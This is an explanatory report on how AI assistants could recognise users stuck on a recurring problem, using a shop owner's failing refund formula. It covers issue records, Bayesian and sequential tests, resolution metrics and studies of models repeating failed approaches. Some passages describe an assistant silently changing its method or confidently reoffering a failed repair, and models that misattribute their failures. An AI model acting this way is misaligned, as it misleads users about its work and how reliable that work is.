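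If a user usually spends $40 on snacks but wants to spend $60 tonight, Jarvis saves the $40 as a lasting fact and keeps the $60 with tonight's task. It adds a fact only when a decision model gives at least an 80% probability that the user is stating something lasting or asking Jarvis to remember it. For the shop owner, Jarvis would save "keeps her accounts in a spreadsheet" as a fact and keep "excluding the duplicates failed on the next export" with a task.

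Jarvis also matches requests to tasks cautiously. If someone says "make it sixty dollars" about a snack plan while Jarvis also has a game on its list, a wrong match would change the game. The software lists the possible actions on existing tasks, and the decision model gives each a probability. Jarvis carries out the most likely action only if its probability is at least 80%. Otherwise it leaves every task unchanged and either answers the request separately or asks the user what they meant.

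In a test that replayed recorded decisions, the model applied the right action to the right task in 252 of 256 cases, but these tasks were few and all recent. Finding records from earlier conversations was harder. The model chooses up to three of twelve candidate records, and for 8 of 80 test questions it rejected all twelve and had nothing to answer from. An assistant that is unsure about a match from last month could ask "Is this the same refund total as before?", which the user could answer in one word.

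### The issue record

If the shop owner's four sessions took place on days 1, 8, 15 and 22, her record after the last one could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the refund total agree with the bank, so that the weekly books balance |
| Request as worded | Fix the formula that adds up refunds |
| Day 1 | Excluded duplicate lines. Total correct when she left. Wrong again with the export of day 8. |
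| Day 8 | Excluded duplicate lines in the new file. Total correct when she left. Wrong again with the export of day 15. |
| Day 15 | Same repair. Total correct when she left. Wrong again with the export of day 22. |
| Day 22 | Same repair. Total correct when she left. Not yet tested on a new export. |
| Not examined | The bank's original file |
| Status | Unknown, after three repairs that failed |
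| Next evidence | The export due on day 29 |

The result of each repair is known only a week later, when she opens the next session. After day 1, the problem's status is unknown. When she returns on day 8, the assistant marks the first repair as failed and changes the problem's status to open. After the second repair, the status is unknown again. An assistant that updated its record only at the end of each session would store four successes.

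The status should change to solved only when evidence from outside the session supports it, such as a correct total on day 29 without another repair. Even a week of correct totals could mislead, because she may have issued no refunds that week. If she never mentions the formula again, the status should stay unknown. The record also keeps her wording separate from the assistant's interpretation of her goal, so that the assistant can correct that interpretation in a later session.

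### When customer services count a problem as solved

Customer-service companies often count a problem as resolved when the customer stops replying. Intercom makes Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses, and charges for it by outcome. Its *Fin pricing* counts a "confirmed resolution" when the customer says the answer was satisfactory, and an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for more help. All four of the shop owner's sessions would count as resolutions under these terms.

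Even a customer's confirmation may not mean that the problem is solved. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a business user complained that Fin closes chats when customers reply "okay thanks" but still have questions. A member of Intercom's support team replied that Fin can treat such a message as a confirmed resolution.

*Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (2024) uses a stricter standard. Its researchers read 400 transcripts and counted an issue as resolved only if the session itself settled it, so a promised follow-up call did not count. By this standard, staff resolved 85% of the simplest contacts and 26% of the most complex. The shop owner's sessions would still count as resolved, because each transcript ends with a correct total.

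Companies can also ask customers afterwards whether the problem is gone. According to *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026), the survey company SQM Group finds that call centres resolve 69% of issues at the first contact. Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* recommends waiting a few days before asking, so that customers have time to try the solution. It warns against counting repeat calls instead, since a customer may be calling about something else.

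Repeat calls also have different causes. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, estimated that 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 were "failure demand" (National Audit Office, 2024, *Customer service*). This category includes calls caused by HMRC's own mistakes and delays, but also calls caused by the callers' errors and calls to check on progress.

A returning customer may use a different channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a 2026 thread on the same forum, the user evidueMaker explains that Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the conversation, but an email three days later starts a new conversation with no link to the first. Another participant suggests matching records by customer instead of by conversation, checking for any contact within 72 hours and again within seven days, and reading a sample to separate old problems from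 new ones. If the AI agent took an action, the company can check the result directly, for example by looking for a promised refund in the payment system.

It is unclear how common such hidden returns are. One person in the thread audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and found only a handful of wrong resolutions. That is one anecdote, and evidueMaker, who suspects the problem is larger, was considering a product to detect it. Detecting returns is easier for a personal assistant than for a support desk if the user always writes from the same account, but the assistant has no record of questions the user takes to a friend or a rival assistant.

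### Calculating the probability

Once sessions are linked, the assistant can combine their flags. Suppose a detector flags 60% of unsolved sessions and 10% of solved ones, and 5% of returning users are stuck. These rates are invented, and the detector's are probably better than a text-only detector would achieve. For simplicity, suppose also that all linked sessions are unsolved for stuck users and solved for everyone else, and that the detector's errors are independent.

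Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds, meaning the probability that the user is stuck divided by the probability that they are not:

odds after the sessions = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Each L is the probability of the detector's result in that session if the problem is unsolved, divided by the probability of the same result if it is solved. A flag has L = 0.60/0.10 = 6, so it multiplies the odds that the problem is unsolved by six. A session without a flag has L = 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, so it cuts those odds by more than half.

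The odds that the user is stuck start at 5/95, or 1/19. Three flagged sessions raise them to 6³/19 = 216/19, or about 11.4, which is a probability of 92%. If one of the three sessions is not flagged, the odds are 6 × 6 × 0.44/19, or about 0.84, and the probability is 46%.

The 92% estimate also depends on all three sessions being about the same problem. If each of the two links between them has a 90% chance of being right, and errors in the links are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If unrelated failures count as "not stuck", the estimate falls to about 0.81 × 92%, or 74%.

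The user's style can have a much larger effect. Someone who swears at everything may set off the detector in 40% of the sessions that go well. If the detector still flags 60% of this person's unsolved sessions, each flag multiplies the odds by only 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Three flags then give odds of 1.5³/19, or about 0.18, which is a 15% probability that this user is stuck, though three flags can make it nearly certain for another user.

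For a very polite user, the general rates instead make the estimate too low. If the detector flags none of the shop owner's four sessions, those rates give her a 0.2% chance of being stuck. But if she is so polite that the detector flags 10% of her sessions whether or not they succeed, the absence of flags is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 5%. Her issue record is much better evidence than either figure because it contains three repairs that failed on the next export.

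### Personal baselines

A detector's mistakes repeat within a person, so the assistant should compare users with their own usual behaviour. It could estimate each person's rate of false flags from sessions that later evidence showed to be successful. With only a few such sessions, the personal rate would be unreliable, so the estimate should start from the general rate and move gradually:

personal rate = (k × general rate + false flags) / (k + successful sessions).

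The number k sets how much evidence it takes to move a user's personal rate away from the general rate. With k = 20 and a general rate of 10%, a user with 4 false flags in 10 successful sessions gets a personal rate of (2 + 4)/30, or 20%. After three new flags, the probability that this user is stuck would be 59%.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that shows the benefit of knowing the user. Participants talked with AI assistants about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, then scored every reply from 1 to 5. A language model had to predict the scores of 6,474 replies to 90 people, and any score of 3 or less counted as dissatisfaction.

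Before judging a conversation about travel, for example, the model received a summary of how the same person had scored conversations on the other subjects. The summary gave that person's average score and described what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. One person might want every detail of an itinerary, while another might prefer a short answer.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score,

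F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the precision and R the recall for disappointing replies. The version with user memory scored 0.366, compared with 0.296 for the best judge that knew nothing about the user.

In a smaller test with 20 users, the same model scored 0.046 without memory and 0.351 with it. Two ways of adjusting its predictions to each user's scoring habits raised the score further. The first shifted all the predictions up or down so that their average matched the user's past average, and it scored 0.393. The second kept the predicted order of the replies but gave them scores in the same proportions as the user had given before. If a user had scored a tenth of earlier replies 2 or lower, the lowest-ranked tenth of the new ones would also get 2 or lower. This version scored 0.405, and larger models with the same memory and adjustment reached only 0.412 and 0.416.

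These results support personal baselines, but the detector is still weak. Participants gave about 16% of the replies in the collection a score of 3 or less, so flagging every reply would give an F1 score of roughly 0.27. The participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, and rated every reply, which ordinary users rarely do. The scores also measure satisfaction rather than whether the advice worked.

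A baseline can also hide repeated failures. If a user's earlier sessions all concern the same stuck problem, frequent frustration will look normal for that person, and the system will stop reacting to it. Matching predictions to the user's past proportion of low scores has the same weakness, because the system will predict no more dissatisfaction than before even if every new reply is bad. Wang, Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing each person's history only from other subjects. When an assistant judges a problem, it should likewise leave that problem out of the baseline.

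### Deciding when to act

The assistant can repeat the calculation after every session, but it has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. Acting earlier will bother more people who aren't stuck, while waiting will put people who are stuck through more failed sessions.

A sequential test sets the rule for stopping in advance. The best-known one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It multiplies the values of L from each session into a running total Λ and compares the total with two limits:

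- If Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, conclude that the user is stuck.
- If Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), conclude that the user is not stuck.
- Otherwise, wait for another session.

Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms among users who aren't stuck, and β is the acceptable rate of missed cases among those who are. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.10. Two flags give Λ = 36, so the test continues. A third raises Λ to 216, which ends the test with the conclusion that the user is stuck. Three sessions in a row without a flag bring Λ down to 0.09, which ends it with the conclusion that the user isn't. If the observations are independent and the rates are right, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer sessions on average.

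The limits can also take the form of a probability. Suppose 1,000 users return, 50 of them are stuck, and each has four sessions. With the detector from the earlier example, two possible thresholds would give these results on average:

| Raise an alarm when the probability reaches | Earliest alarm | Stuck users found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | After session 2 | 27 of 50 | 11 of 950 |
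| 90% | After session 3 | 11 of 50 | 1 of 950 |

The lower threshold finds more than twice as many stuck users but causes eleven times as many false alarms. It could be reasonable if the alarm only makes the assistant ask whether last week's repair is still working, but too low if the alarm calls in a member of staff. For the user who sets off the detector in 40% of successful sessions, the lower threshold would have a 24% chance of causing a false alarm within four sessions.

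Wang, Cai and colleagues faced a similar choice when they compared Jarvis's decision model with two general language models. For each model, they picked the confidence threshold that allowed the most task changes while keeping wrong changes to at most 1%. Jarvis works within seconds, however, so its designers could measure the harm from delay directly by counting how often an outdated task finished before the correction arrived.

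Wald's test assumes that the user's situation stays the same, but a working spreadsheet can break after months. If the assistant simply kept multiplying, six quiet sessions would push Λ down to 0.008, and three flags afterwards would raise it only to 1.7. A variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, prevents old successes from hiding new trouble. It works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and never lets the total fall below zero:

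Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log Lₙ).

Three flags in a row then count at least as much after a long good spell as they would for a new user. But the test never permanently clears anyone, so every user will cause a false alarm if the test runs long enough.

### Users who never return

All of these methods can detect a repeated failure only if the user comes back. Suppose one assistant fails 20% of its users and 80% of those return with the same problem, while another fails 40% and only 30% of those return with the same problem. The first has a repeat rate of 16% and the second 12%, so the second looks better even though it fails twice the share of its users.

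*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes in a company, includes a simulated call centre. A caller who hangs up before getting an answer calls again with a certain probability, and otherwise the simulation counts the contact as lost. A real company's records contain no such label, so users who gave up look the same as users whose problem was solved.

Waiting for stronger evidence means missing more users who give up. Suppose 30% of stuck users give up after each failed session. Only 49% would return for a third session, and a rule that needs three flags in a row would catch just 11% of the original group. A rule that acts after two flags would catch 25% by the end of the second session. The users who remain are also the most persistent, so a detector trained on their conversations may not recognise someone who is about to leave.

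Predictions of who will return aren't reliable enough to make a user's absence good evidence that they succeeded. Kotov and colleagues tried to predict which searchers would come back to a task later in the week. In a sample where 16% returned, their best model identified 31% of those who did, and 72% of its predictions of a return were right.

Surveys can reach some of the missing users, but people choose whether to answer. In May 2026, 83.1% of respondents told HMRC that they had managed to do what they needed that day (HMRC, 2026). The sample is self-selecting, according to HMRC's *Definitions for metrics used in the performance report* (2026). In a six-week study published in December 2024, tax agents who got through to HMRC fully resolved their query in only 34% of cases, according to ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026). Missing respondents may explain little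 of the gap, because agents probably bring harder questions than the general public.

A company could instead contact a random sample of users whose records show no recent activity and report separately how many don't answer. If it wrote to 100 of them and 40 replied, 10 of whom still had the problem, the total in the sample with the problem could be anywhere from 10 to 70. The company could narrow that range without more replies by checking results directly, such as whether a promised refund arrived.

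## What the assistant can do differently

Once an assistant has good evidence that a user is stuck, it should stop offering the same kind of help. The right alternative depends on why the problem keeps coming back. A new method may be enough if the old one was faulty, but it won't help someone who is waiting for a consulate to process their papers.

### Six possible responses

This table starts with the response that intrudes least on the user.

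| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silently try another method | The goal is clear and the last method failed | The user can't check a change they don't know about |
| Ask a diagnostic question | The goal or the cause is unclear | The user has to do more work and sees no progress |
| Name the pattern | Several attempts have failed in the same way | The user finds the reminder unwelcome |
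| Admit a limit | The assistant can't do the job | The assistant gives up on something it could have done |
| Suggest another source of help | Someone else controls the cause | The user wastes a phone call or a trip |
| Stop | The user wants to drop the subject, or a refusal was justified | The user still needs help |

An assistant should choose from the list based on the situation, not work through it in order. If it can't open web pages, it should say so at the first request. If it has good reason to refuse to help someone read a partner's messages, it should explain why and then stop looking for new ways to satisfy the request. None of the six items on the list is needed for a novelist who keeps revising a chapter.

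More intrusive responses need stronger evidence. Let p be the probability that the response suits the user's situation, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile on average when

p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a diagnostic question saves a stuck user 20 minutes and wastes one minute for anyone else. It is worth asking if the chance that the user is stuck is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a referral to the bank's helpline also saves 20 minutes when it is right but wastes 30 when it is wrong, the chance that it is right has to be above 60%. Flags from several sessions can be enough to justify the question, which depends only on whether the user is stuck, but they aren't enough to justify the referral, because they don't show that the bank is responsible.

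### Working through the refund problem

Suppose the assistant had used the shop owner's issue record from her second session. On day 8 she reports that the refund total is wrong again. Without telling her, the assistant switches to a new formula that ignores any refund whose amount has already appeared in the file. The total comes out right and she leaves.

The following week, two customers each return a $40 item. The bank lists four rows of $40, the formula counts only one, and the refund total is $40 too low. This is arguably worse than the original error. She used to come back because the total was obviously too high. Now it looks plausible, and she doesn't know that the rule has changed. She may stop coming back, and a system that counted her visits would record that as a success.

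On day 8, the assistant could have avoided this guess by asking her to paste every row that the bank exported for a single refund. Suppose the two rows have the same reference number, and the bank labels one "issued" and the other "settled". The assistant can then see the cause, and also that removing duplicates within each file isn't enough, because a refund issued on Friday and settled on Monday may appear in two weekly files. Counting only the settled rows solves both problems and fits her goal of matching the bank account.

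If the assistant has already made three failed repairs by day 22, it should also name the pattern. It could say that each of its last three repairs stopped working with the next export, and that it wants to see the bank's file before it changes the formula again. This gives her a reason to send a file it has never asked for. If the file doesn't show the cause, the assistant should say that it can't tell what the paired rows mean and suggest that she ask the bank. She wouldn't have had such a specific question on day 8.

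### How users recover from friction

Users also change their approach when a conversation goes wrong. Shao and colleagues studied what users do, using their random sample of nearly 250,000 conversations from Claude's consumer website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic's analysis tool Clio had a model answer them for each one. Anthropic shared only grouped results, so the researchers did not see the conversations themselves.

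Among the 49.7% of conversations that had friction, the model alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because of things it couldn't do (28.5%) or because it invented facts (8.3%). The user alone was the source in 19.4%, nearly always through a vague request. In the rest, both contributed. The assistant should ask a diagnostic question when a request is vague, and admit its own limits when they are the source of the friction.

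Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In 49.7% they repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or pasting in missing material, and in 22.3% they repeated or reworded the request. Some did neither and wrote only a terse command or a vague complaint, which left the model to work out what was wrong.

Conversations most often ended productively when the user gave the model something new to work with. They did so in 81.5% of cases where the user challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for a simpler output, and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording failed more often than other responses. Conversations ended unproductively in 19.8% of cases where the user changed only the language of a request, and in 40.4% where they reworded it after removing an image.

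The gap between challenging and rewording may be smaller than it looks, because the study also had a "mixed" category. When users reworded, 19.8% of results were unproductive, but some of the other 80.2% may have been mixed rather than productive. Up to 18.5% of the conversations in which users challenged the model could have been unproductive.

These figures are also correlations. People who challenge a model's reasoning may know more about the subject or have problems that are easier to solve. Someone who removes an image and tries again may be asking for something the assistant can't do, however the request is worded. A model also judged which conversations were productive, and the researchers could not check its labels against the Claude conversations. Because the study did not follow users into new chats, it may have missed some of the worst outcomes.

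The results suggest that when a user writes only "wrong again", the assistant could try questioning its last explanation before it produces another answer. In the shop owner's case, it would ask what the next export would look like if the formula were the cause.

### Whether models abandon a failed approach

Seeing its own earlier wrong answer can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted incorrect answers into conversations as if the model had already given them. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by up to 38% in maths and 40% in coding. In smaller models, performance worsened as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Nobody told the models that the answers were wrong, and an assistant is in the same position when a polite user thanks it for a faulty repair.

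Pointing out the failure doesn't always help. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models a record of a failed action and measured whether it made them less likely to repeat that action. If C is the conversation before the attempt, a the failed action and o the error message, the "corrective gain" is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability that the model writes the action. A positive G means that the record discourages repetition. It was negative for all six models. When the models had four actions to choose from, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards.

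Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect remained. The models were therefore mostly copying the text of the action, whether or not the message reported an error. Telling the models not to repeat the action made no difference. Replacing the exact action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt led to exact repeats most often, because it restored the conversation that had led to the mistake.

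These models were far smaller than those in current assistants, but tests on larger ones also support describing old replies rather than keeping them word for word. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the assistant's past replies in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. Four models, including GPT-5.2, often answered at least as well as they did with the full history. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data and then asked for a different plotting method. With the old code in view, the model copied a setting that didn't belong in the new version. Deleting the whole history, however, made the answers much worse.

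*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations in which a user pressed a false claim. When the user withdrew the claim, accuracy returned to normal in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and test. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored normal accuracy in 11. Models that reason at length before answering may be less vulnerable, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that earlier errors no longer caused further ones when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode.

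Recent models can also learn from their failures. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models control of a simulated robot arm and tasks with a hidden trap, such as a transparent lid over a box. Each model had up to three attempts. In one condition the model kept the history of its failures, and in the other a fresh copy started each retry without that history.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Within three, no history | Within three, with history |
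|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

The history helped a great deal, but the models still struggled to work out why they had failed. On the hardest traps, agents that knew only that the last attempt had failed tended to make the same choice again. When GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they blamed a slip in 51% of attempts and adjusted details such as speed or force. When told the cause, Opus 5.5 recovered in 93% of cases instead of 43%, and Astra in 71% instead of 29%. The shop owner's assistant makes a similar mistake if it keeps adjusting the formula when the fault is in the file.

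*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which memory didn't help. GPT-5.6-Sol retried levels it had failed in a puzzle where the player removes screws and has to keep some holes free for later moves. It had either no memory of the failed attempt, the full history, or a summary it had written itself. None of the 72 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. In all 24 summaries, the model blamed problems such as a click that didn't register or something it hadn't observed, and it never mentioned that the free holes had run out.

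The puzzle may have been harder to learn from because a bad move caused trouble only several moves later. The shop owner's problem has a similar delay, since each repair works for a week. An assistant might therefore remember all her sessions and still draw the wrong lesson.

A better record may help. Xie and colleagues wrote instructions that told the agent to test its assumptions, recheck finished steps, write a short factual note after a failure, and change at least one decisive choice on the next attempt. With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, though the test did not show which instruction was responsible. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that lessons from failed runs helped agents more than lessons from successful ones. Lessons stored on their own also caused some regressions, so the researchers recommend keeping them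 with the evidence they came from.

In the shop owner's case, the issue record should describe the old repair without reproducing the formula. On the next attempt, the assistant should examine something different, because rewriting the same formula would not count as a new approach.

### Advice that comes too early or too late

Even a good change of strategy can come at the wrong time for the user. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied this in mental health support, where a person's needs can change from one session to the next. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and varied each user's tone and health knowledge. This gave 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. About halfway through two thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

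The researchers worked with three clinicians to define four stages of recovery and the kind of advice that suits each. Advice was premature if it ran ahead of the user, for example by proposing a long-term routine to someone who needed help getting through the next hour. It was lagging if it fell behind, as when the assistant offered another breathing exercise to someone who was ready to find a therapist. Advice that the user had asked for did not count as premature. The two rates were

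premature rate = premature advice / all advice,

lagging rate = lagging advice / advice given when the user was ready for next steps.

The share of premature advice was 20.8% when users never mentioned the crisis again and 14.9% when they returned to it in later sessions. The rate of lagging advice did not reliably improve. Lagging advice was most common after an anxiety crisis, at 41.6% if the user didn't bring the crisis up again and 25.8% if they did.

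The rate of premature advice also depended on what happened when the user came back:

| What the user does on returning to the crisis | Premature advice |
|---|---|
| Shows strong distress, then disengages | 18.4% |
| Reflects on the crisis and commits to a next step | 10.1% |
| Feels both progress and hopelessness | 7.7% |
| Claims to be fine but shows signs of distress | 3.4% |

So the assistant was most likely to push ahead with users who weren't making progress. This matters whenever a problem is stuck, because repeated failure can look like a reason to propose something more ambitious. If someone has ignored three suggestions to call a therapist, a detailed six-month plan probably won't help. The assistant would do better to ask what made the call difficult.

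Only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis contained something the clinicians considered unproductive, but the assistant often left out expected support. Among users who didn't return to the crisis, it did so in 82.7% of sessions for anxiety, 61.4% for self-harm and 59.3% for suicidal thoughts. Most often, it failed to follow up or to help plan the next step.

These results come from one assistant, built on Gemma 4 31B, and users played by another model. Language models also labelled the users' stages and the advice. The study did not measure anyone's wellbeing, so it can show that an assistant's timing is poor by the clinicians' standard, but not how much this would harm real people. Min and colleagues also leave open whether an assistant should bring up a past crisis itself. A check-in might prevent a relapse or be an unwanted reminder.

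### Raising the pattern unasked

The same question comes up with less serious problems. The main reason to point out a pattern is that it can save the user time. The shop owner knows she keeps coming back, but she may not know the assistant has made the same repair each time. If she knew, she might decline a fourth attempt and look for the cause elsewhere.

Honesty is another reason to mention earlier failures. If the assistant has a record of three failed repairs and confidently offers the same one again, it misleads her about how likely the repair is to last. Silence can also lead users to blame themselves. Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025), in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, surveyed 62 software engineers about their reactions when a model's responses fell short. Those who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often criticised themselves for not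 writing the right prompt.

A user may not want the assistant to bring up the past. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what AI companions (chat programs designed for company) remembered about them. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another had deliberately opened a new conversation and didn't want an old personal issue brought into it. A reminder can also expose private information if someone else is looking at the screen.

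Pointing out a repeated failure may also intrude on the user's autonomy. The shop owner may know that the repair is temporary and prefer two minutes of patching each week to an afternoon with the bank's files. Other users may be content, like the novelist, and take a remark about their repeated visits as criticism. *MemUse* (2026) links unprompted recall to lower satisfaction than recall that users start themselves.

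But people also dislike having to repeat themselves. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed was frustrated at having to repeat instructions. Another liked it when her companion asked whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet, because it continued something they had been doing together. The interviews can't show how common these preferences are, and people may expect different things from a companion than from a spreadsheet assistant.

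Guo and colleagues used the interviews to design a procedure with four options for each memory: ignore it, let it shape the reply without mentioning it, mention it, or ask first. They tested it on 80 scenarios with five models. Two models acting as judges chose the replies written with the procedure more often, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. But the advantage was not statistically clear for the GPT and Claude models, and no users judged the replies.

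The objections are strongest when the user has moved on to something else. If the shop owner asks for a birthday message, the assistant has no good reason to mention her refunds. The objections are much weaker when she opens a session by writing that the total is wrong again, since she has raised the subject herself and the earlier repairs affect what she should do next. Then the assistant should tell her about the failed repairs, unless it has reason to think she already knows and doesn't mind.

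The assistant should also keep to what it knows. It can say "My last three repairs stopped working when you loaded a new file", which describes its own work and which the user can check, rather than "You have been struggling with this for weeks", which is a guess about the user's feelings. For a sensitive subject such as debt or illness, the assistant could first ask whether the user wants it to use earlier conversations, without naming the subject.

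She should be able to answer that the weekly patch is fine. The assistant should then add her answer to the issue record and stop raising the pattern, unless the error could now do her more harm, for example because she is using the same totals in a tax return.

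## Tests that follow a user over many sessions

A new approach can only be judged in later sessions, because each of the shop owner's repairs worked until the next export. Researchers have built several tests that follow one user for weeks or months. Most measure whether the assistant remembers what the user said. Remembering helps with a stuck problem, but it isn't enough for the assistant to recognise one.

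### Recall tests

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, established the usual format, in which a model receives a long history of conversations and then answers questions about it. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers had tested 52 memory systems. Of all the cases in which a system had a result on a benchmark, or standard test, 62% involved LoCoMo or LongMemEval.

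*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the questions in LoCoMo and 85% of those in LongMemEval require evidence from no more than two earlier sessions. LoCoMo also contains no updates to earlier information, and LongMemEval has at most two updates before a question.

A typical recall question about the shop owner would be "Which program does she use for her accounts?", which the assistant can answer from one session. To recognise that she is stuck, the assistant has to combine all four sessions and see that the same complaint followed each repair. Unlike with a recall question, it also has to do this unprompted, because a user who writes "the total is too high" isn't asking it to look at the past.

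### Recall and satisfaction

*MemUse* tests whether better recall makes users more satisfied. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion called Luke, built on GPT-4.1-mini. They rated each of their 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7.

The researchers randomly gave each session one of seven kinds of memory. In the simplest, Luke had only a summary of earlier conversations. In three others, it could also see the most important 10% of the user's earlier messages, the most important 50%, or all of them. In the last three, it had the summary and ten messages found by searching one of those same three sets.

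Accuracy on questions from existing recall tests ranged from 19.7% when the assistant had only a summary to 70.1% when it had every earlier message. But users were about equally satisfied with each kind of memory, with average ratings within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for summaries alone. A standard deviation here is the usual spread of one person's ratings. This comparison used 1,270 sessions from 29 users, after the researchers removed people who gave almost the same rating every time and two whose messages looked copied.

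Recalling more than a summary made no measurable difference to people keeping a diary. Luke always had at least a summary, so the result doesn't show that memory is useless. A missing detail may also matter more to someone trying to fix a spreadsheet.

Users rarely needed Luke's memory in an obvious way. The researchers found 147 moments, in about 3.5% of sessions, when the user or Luke explicitly brought up an earlier session. In 72 of them, the user asked what Luke remembered or referred to something they had already told it, and the researchers turned these into a test.

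When the model could see every earlier message, it correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but it used only 7.9% of those facts in its ordinary replies. For example, one user planned to relax with music the model had recommended. The model replied that it hoped the music would bring "calm and comfort" but didn't name any of it. When the researchers asked which artists it had recommended, it listed them correctly.

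The 7.9% figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because a natural reply to that user wouldn't list every artist. By a more lenient measure, 22.2% of replies showed some memory of the subject. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 53.4% with only a summary, but its score didn't improve steadily when it was given more of the history.

In another experiment, the model wrote notes on the relevant details and then received those notes before replying. Even when the notes were correct, it left the details out of its reply in 37 of 48 cases. An assistant could therefore have an accurate issue record for the shop owner and still offer her the same formula.

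Satisfaction ratings were also higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered, by 0.56 standard deviations in the 48 rated sessions where users had brought up the past. Accuracy on direct questions was not associated with satisfaction. The 48 sessions came from only 16 people, and the researchers didn't control which replies showed memory, so this is weak evidence that remembering caused the higher ratings.

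The trial also offers some evidence about users having to repeat themselves. When people continued subjects from earlier sessions, longer messages were associated with lower ratings. The researchers think these users were supplying context that Luke had lost, as the shop owner would be if she had to explain her spreadsheet again every week. However, people may also write more when a problem in their life continues, and give lower ratings because they are having a bad day.

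### Learning from corrections

Another way to measure the burden on users is to count how often they have to correct the assistant. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 simulated users, each played by a language model. Each user had three preferences about how the assistant should help, such as giving short answers with the main points at the end. The users worked through 20 problems in subjects such as maths, logic and medicine, one per session.

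The simulated user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see. If a reply is helpful and follows the user's preferences, the user adds to the draft. If a reply breaks a preference, the user says so and leaves the draft unchanged. The researchers count these corrections to measure user effort, and also record whether the final draft is right and how long the conversation lasts.

After each session, the assistant writes a reflection on what it learned about the user's preferences and updates its memory, which it receives at the start of the next session. With this memory, the model Llama-3.3-70B needed 1.96 corrections per session instead of 2.98 and solved 46.4% of problems instead of 41.8%. Most of the reduction in corrections came within the first five sessions.

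A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gained almost nothing from memory until the researchers trained it to write better reflections. It first learned from examples, then wrote several reflections on each conversation. Another model scored how well each reflection covered the user's corrections without inventing anything, and training made the higher-scoring reflections more likely. Qwen solved 36.2% of problems without memory, 35.2% with memory before training and 39.6% with memory after training, while corrections fell from 2.67 to 2.01 per session.

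The researchers also asked 19 people to complete three sessions each with and without memory. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Among people who switched between writing, maths and coding, the median was 4 turns with memory and 8 without, although participants felt the assistant adapted less well across different kinds of task. Participants had taken on preferences for the study, so they may have stated them more consistently than people state their own.

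These sessions test whether an assistant learns how a user likes to work. No problem appears in more than one session. The shop owner would also score zero for user effort in all four of her sessions, because she never corrects the assistant.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing repeated failure. It follows four simulated users for 99 sessions each, over four simulated months. The users remember earlier sessions, so a user who has corrected the same mistake twice may react more urgently the third time. The test covers 14 preferences, including whether the assistant should send unrequested reminders.

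Random guessing would have chosen the right setting for a preference 45.2% of the time. Assistants without memory were right 49.6% of the time, and three systems that searched stored memories were no better, at about 50%. Assistants that kept their notes in a single file and read all of it reached 59.2%.

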